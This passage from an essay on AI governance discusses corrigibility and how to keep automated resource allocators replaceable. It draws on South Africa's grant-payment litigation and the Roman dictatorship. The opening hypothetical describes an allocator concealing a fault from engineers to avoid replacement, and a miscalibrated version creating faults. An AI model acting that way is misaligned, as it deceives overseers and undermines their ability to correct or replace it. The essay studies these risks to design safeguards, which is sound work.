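The people in charge of Robodebt resisted correction, but its software did not. A more capable AI that plans ahead might resist as well. Suppose an allocator's only aim is to supply as many hours of electricity as possible. It predicts 100 million hours if it keeps running and 60 million if engineers replace it with a cruder program. It then discovers a small fault in its own work, and reporting the fault would give it an even chance of being replaced. It can expect about 80 million hours if it reports the fault and about 100 million if it hides it. It would therefore have a reason to hide the fault even without a fear of being shut down or a desire for power.

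A corrigible allocator would report the fault and let the engineers replace it anyway. Its designers could credit it with an extra 40 million hours whenever people replace it, so that it gains nothing by hiding faults. But the credit has to be exact. With 30 million it would still prefer to hide the fault, and with 50 million it would prefer to be replaced and might create faults to make that happen. Even with exactly 40 million, it would have no reason of its own to keep the off switch working. Rost is right that corrigibility depends on further technical progress.

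### An off switch that nobody can use

Even a perfectly corrigible allocator may be impossible to switch off in practice, because people need what it supplies. South Africa faced this problem with Cash Paymaster Services, the company that paid its social grants. In 2013 the Constitutional Court held that the company's contract was invalid, but let the payments continue while the grant agency found a replacement. The agency later promised to take over by 31 March 2017. According to the judgment in *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (Froneman and Madlanga, 2017), the agency knew from April 2016 that it wouldn't be ready, but told the court only in February 2017.

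Two weeks before the deadline, the court ordered the company to keep paying grants for another year, because nobody else could pay them. A year later it extended the arrangement by six months for people who received their grants in cash, as Judge Jafta explained. The court had full authority to end the contract, and everyone accepted its ruling, but the unlawful arrangement continued for about five years because stopping it would have left people without money for food.

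Shutting down a faulty water allocator can do more harm than leaving it on during repairs. Suppose a fault leaves 2,000 homes without water, and engineers need 60 days to fix it while the system runs. That is 120,000 household-days without water. If the region switched the allocator off, needed ten days to install a replacement, and had 50,000 homes without water during that time, the total would be 500,000 household-days. A responsible official would leave the faulty system on. If the region had a good fallback and only 5,000 homes lost water over those ten days, the total would be 50,000 household-days, and the official should switch it off.

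### Keeping the switch usable

The most important remedy is therefore fallback capacity, another way to supply people that is ready before anyone needs it. It doesn't have to be as good as the allocator. A fixed ration for each person, valves that staff can turn by hand and a printed list of homes with dialysis machines might be enough for ten days. The authority has to test these by using them, since the South African agency's promise also looked adequate on paper.

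A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad rule and preserves the old system while people test the new one. South Africa changed its grant rules for the whole country at once. If it had tried the new rules in one district first, it could have seen applications halve there and asked people why they had not applied. But people elsewhere have to wait for any improvement, which matters if the new system would save lives.

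A directing body could also give the allocator a mandate that lapses unless a legislature renews it. The best-known precedent is the Roman dictatorship. In emergencies, the Republic gave one man sweeping powers for a particular task, such as fighting a war, and for no more than six months. This seems to have worked for about three centuries. But in 82 BC Sulla became dictator without a time limit. He later resigned, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both men had loyal armies, so nobody could enforce the old limit.

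The early dictatorships could end safely partly because Rome's ordinary officials stayed in office and could take over again. An allocator's mandate would need a similar fallback. If the region can't manage without the system, the legislature will renew the mandate every time, just as South Africa's court twice kept an expiring contract going. The law could require the authority to run on its fallback for a day before each renewal vote, so that legislators know they can refuse. People's entitlements shouldn't lapse along with the mandate. South Africa has extended its relief grant a year at a time, and IEJ complains that this leaves recipients unsure whether they will keep it.

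Competing systems make replacement easier. If two companies each ran half the region's water network and could take over the other's half, the authority could dismiss either one. This requires paying for spare capacity, and it helps little if both systems rely on the same faulty register. It also works only if the authority owns the pipes, valves and records, since a company that owned them could make itself as hard to replace as Cash Paymaster Services was.

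Finally, people have to keep practising the work. Reviewing an AI's schedules doesn't teach anyone to write one under pressure, and reviewers who have never done the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Staff could ration water by hand in a different district one day a month. If 10,000 homes went without water for an extra half hour each time, that would add up to 2,500 household-days a year. In the earlier example, a good fallback saved 450,000 household-days in a single shutdown. If practice made that difference, it would prevent as much loss as it caused even if the region shut the allocator down only once in 180 years. The better the AI performs, the more this practice will look like a waste of time, so the mandate should require it.

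### When reversal is too easy

Easy reversal can also undo a fair allocation. Suppose a legislature adopts plan B, which raises the highlanders' welfare from 20 to 45, and the city, which has 60 percent of the voters, then elects a new majority that prefers plan A. If a simple vote can change the allocator's aim, the highlanders could be back at 20 the next day. A new ruler could do the same by decree, and a perfectly corrigible allocator would comply. Under the old system, many officials would have had to carry out the change, and some might have objected or delayed.

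But making every change difficult would protect bad allocations as well as good ones. If plan A had come first, the same obstacles would have kept the highlanders at 20. It seems better to make some changes easier than others. A single judge could be allowed to restore a family's water or pause a new rule, while lowering the guaranteed minimum might take a two-thirds vote and a year's delay, so the city's 60 percent couldn't do it alone. The fallback would have to respect the minimum too, or a majority could get around it by switching the allocator off.

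This is a problem in a severe drought, when the authority may be unable to supply the minimum and can't wait a year for permission to lower it. The law could allow emergency cuts that expire after a few weeks and fall equally on everyone except people with urgent medical needs. No voting rule would stop a ruler who controls the army and the engineers, as Caesar's example suggests.

A majority should still be able to choose a less generous allocation, as long as it stays above the minimum. The applicants' lawyer in South Africa similarly argued that if the government wants fewer people to receive the relief grant, it should change the eligibility criteria openly instead of relying on barriers and faulty databases to keep people out. Voters can then see what the government has decided and vote against it.
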